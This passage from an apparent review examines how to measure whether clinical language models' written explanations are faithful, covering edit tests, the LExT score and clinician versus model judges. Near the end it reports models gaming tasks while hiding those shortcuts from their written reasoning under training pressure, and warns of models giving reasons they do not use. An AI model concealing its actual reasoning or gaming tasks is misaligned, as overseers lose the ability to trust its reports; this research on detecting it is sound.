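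All of these experiments compare inputs with outputs. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a review, found no clinical study that measured how far a model's written reasoning diverges from its internal states. The three medical experiments also used multiple-choice questions, where a single fact often matters less than it would in a diagnosis prediction based on two short visits.

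### Length, repetition and edits

In prose, conciseness is measured as length, which is easy to count but is a poor guide to an explanation's quality. Two of the models that Xu and colleagues tested wrote about 21 words of reasoning on average, compared with about 160 for the rest. In one of these two models, both the reasoning and the answer missed 89% of the edits, and in the other they missed 96%, partly because the text was too short to mention the altered detail. Two models trained to reason at length wrote far more, but cutting their reasoning short left the answer unchanged for 93% of questions.

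Counting the separate facts in a text would be closer to SHy's Complexity score, but it might not capture reading time. In Hou and Wang's survey, 10 of the 15 clinicians who preferred written reasons thought they saved considerable or significant time, as did 9 of the 12 who preferred LIME's highlighted words.

A researcher could measure distinctness in prose by listing the facts in an explanation and dividing the number of distinct facts by the total. If the woman's explanation mentioned "high blood pressure" in one sentence and "hypertension" in the next, the software would have to recognize them as the same diagnosis. Writers also repeat terms for good reason. For example, a writer linking kidney disease to both diabetes and heart failure may have to name it twice.

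Editability changes the most. A clinician can rewrite a sentence more easily than a set of weights, but the prediction may not change as a result. A system like that of Wang, Ghaffari and colleagues adds the reasons after ranking the diagnoses, so editing them cannot change the ranking. If the reasoning comes first, the clinician can correct it and have the model continue from there, but even then the answer may not change. One model that Xu and colleagues tested changed its answer at most 1% of the time after they replaced a decisive word in its reasoning.

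A model can also fail in the opposite way, by accepting every edit. The models that followed the wrong hints that Afolabi and colleagues gave them would probably accept a clinician's mistakes too, so a test of editability should include wrong edits as well as right ones.

### Scoring the medical content

*On the Automatic Assessment of Natural Language Expert Explanations in Medicine* (Marro, Collias and colleagues, 2023) describes an early attempt to score written explanations automatically by comparing them with a medical knowledge base. It uses 206 exam cases for which Spanish doctors had explained the correct diagnosis. The software finds the symptoms in a case and matches them to the Human Phenotype Ontology, a standard vocabulary of more than 13,000 abnormalities that also records how often each occurs in a disease.

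Each symptom then receives points as a possible reason:

| Condition | Points |
|---|---|
| Belongs to the correct diagnosis | +1 |
| Belongs to the correct diagnosis and occurs in over 70% of patients with it | +1 |
| Belongs only to the correct diagnosis and occurs in under 30% of patients | +2 |
| Also belongs to another candidate diagnosis | −1 |

A common symptom shared with another disease scores 1, while a rare symptom found only in the correct disease scores 3. A symptom the patient lacks can also earn a point if it is very common in one of the wrong diagnoses, because its absence is evidence against that diagnosis.

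Anyone can check why a reason got its score, which is an advantage. But the matching is weak, with the right standard term among the software's top five candidates only 53% of the time. The rules also require the correct diagnosis, which is unknown when a model makes a forecast. They score the choice of symptoms but not the text's claims about them.

Shailya, Rajpal and colleagues (2025), in *LExT*, combined plausibility (P) and faithfulness (F) in one score for medical explanations:

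LExT = 2PF / (P + F)

This is the harmonic mean, as in F1. Plausibility averages correctness and consistency. Correctness measures how similar the text is to an expert's explanation, adjusted for the medical terms they share. Consistency measures how little that similarity varies when the researchers repeat or reword the question.

Faithfulness has three parts. The first checks whether the explanation answers questions that another model generated about it. The second rewrites the explanation to support the opposite answer and checks whether the model switches its answer. The third removes the words that the model identified as essential and checks whether the model then outputs that it has too little information.

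They tested six small models on cases about pain treatment and questions about medical research. Two of the models changed places between the datasets:

| Model and dataset | Plausibility | Faithfulness | LExT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, pain cases | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Gemma, pain cases | 0.79 | 0.23 | 0.36 |
| Llama 3, research questions | 0.74 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| Gemma, research questions | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

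Plausibility scores differ little between models, partly because of how they are calculated. Half of the score is consistency, which is 1 minus the variance of scores between 0 and 1. That variance is always small, so every model got at least 0.96 for consistency. The published faithfulness scores seem to leave out the question-answering part, since they equal the average of the other two parts in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset.

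The rest is hard to interpret as faithfulness. A model that adopts whatever text it reads would do well on the switching test, but the same tendency can lead a model to follow a wrong hint. A single score also hides the difference that matters most to a clinician. Gemma's LExT score of 0.36 on the pain cases comes from explanations that sound right but score poorly on faithfulness. A model with 0.36 on both plausibility and faithfulness would get the same LExT score, but its explanations would be less likely to mislead.

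### Ratings by clinicians and language models

Clinicians can also rate prose directly. Afolabi and colleagues had five physicians score the models' answers to 30 patients' questions on logical consistency, accuracy, completeness, urgency and potential harm, each from 1 to 5. Ten laypeople rated the same answers for trustworthiness, ease of understanding and whether they could act on them. The physicians' ratings differed clearly between the models, while the laypeople rated all three about equally well. Physicians in *AI Consilium* (2026) scored the reasoning, the opinion and the final conclusion separately on eight criteria, each from 0 to 3.

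Afolabi and colleagues describe their physicians' scores as measures of faithfulness, but the physicians saw only the text. Such ratings measure plausibility.

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) documents the growing use of language models as judges, which researchers turn to because physicians' time is expensive. These judges do well on narrow questions. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), they extracted diagnoses from text and decided whether a reply echoed a clinician, with an F1 of at least 0.97 against an experienced clinician's review. In *MedCaseAgent* (2026), a judge and clinicians agreed on 23 to 26 of 30 assessments for each of four qualities, including factual accuracy and omissions.

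Language models do worse on broader judgments. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked three models whether replies to patients' medical questions left out important information. The models' AUROC against clinicians' judgments ranged from 0.49 to 0.66, where 0.50 is chance. When a model and the clinicians agreed that a reply was incomplete, their reasons fully matched only 24.6% of the time. For one reply, the clinician's reason was a missing warning about weights that could drop on the abdomen, while the model's was a missing warning about conditions such as preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy.

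Newer AI judges still don't match expert ratings closely. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), judges and specialists generally agreed on which AI tool was best, but their ratings correlated at only 0.47 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.27 for Claude Opus 4.8. Combining several judges lowered the correlation to −0.07. Judges can also be too lenient. All four in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) approved more replies than the stricter of two clinicians did on the same 50 items.

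Language models are probably most useful for narrow tasks within a faithfulness test. Xu and colleagues used one to judge whether a model's reasoning reflected an edit. Its judgments matched human labels much better than those of a rule that searched for the new word (a kappa of 0.75 versus 0.41, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

In their November 2026 study of intensive care, Yeo and colleagues used both kinds of rater on prose that described another model's predictions. Their method extracts concepts from a trained network, each a set of measurements over a stretch of time. A language model then wrote explanations from the patient's data, the prediction and either the most important concepts or the individual measurements that Integrated Gradients ranked highest. Another prompt had a language model compare 50 pairs of these texts:

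| Quality | Preferred concepts | Preferred measurements | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in terms of medical concepts | 33 | 15 | 2 |
| Clinical actionability | 32 | 18 | 0 |
| Faithfulness | 15 | 11 | 24 |

Majority votes among four clinicians favored the concepts on the same two qualities and were nearly tied on faithfulness. Much of the advantage came from the concepts' names, which a language model had also written. Without the names, the concepts no longer clearly beat the measurements.

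The near tie on faithfulness is unsurprising, since readers can't tell from the text what the network relied on. Yeo and colleagues acknowledge that a language model with strong medical knowledge can write a fluent explanation from any source. A useful control would be to give the language model randomly chosen concepts and see whether the raters notice.

### Scores used in training

Once written reasons can be scored, developers may want to train models to score higher. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. In that run, mentions of shortcuts (gaming the task instead of doing it) fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts taken without mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

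Training a diagnosis model to write plausible reasons could teach it to give reasons it doesn't use, just as Li and colleagues' penalty could teach a model to highlight sensible words it doesn't rely on. A model that counts hospital visits could raise its plausibility score by leaving them out of its explanation while still counting them.

Developers can avoid this by using plausibility scores only to evaluate a finished model. Training on an altered-fact test would be safer, because better wording alone can't make a prediction respond to a fact. But a model could still learn to mention every fact in the record, so its reasons would always include the altered one. This would not improve Matton and colleagues' correlation, which depends on the model citing influential facts more often than others.
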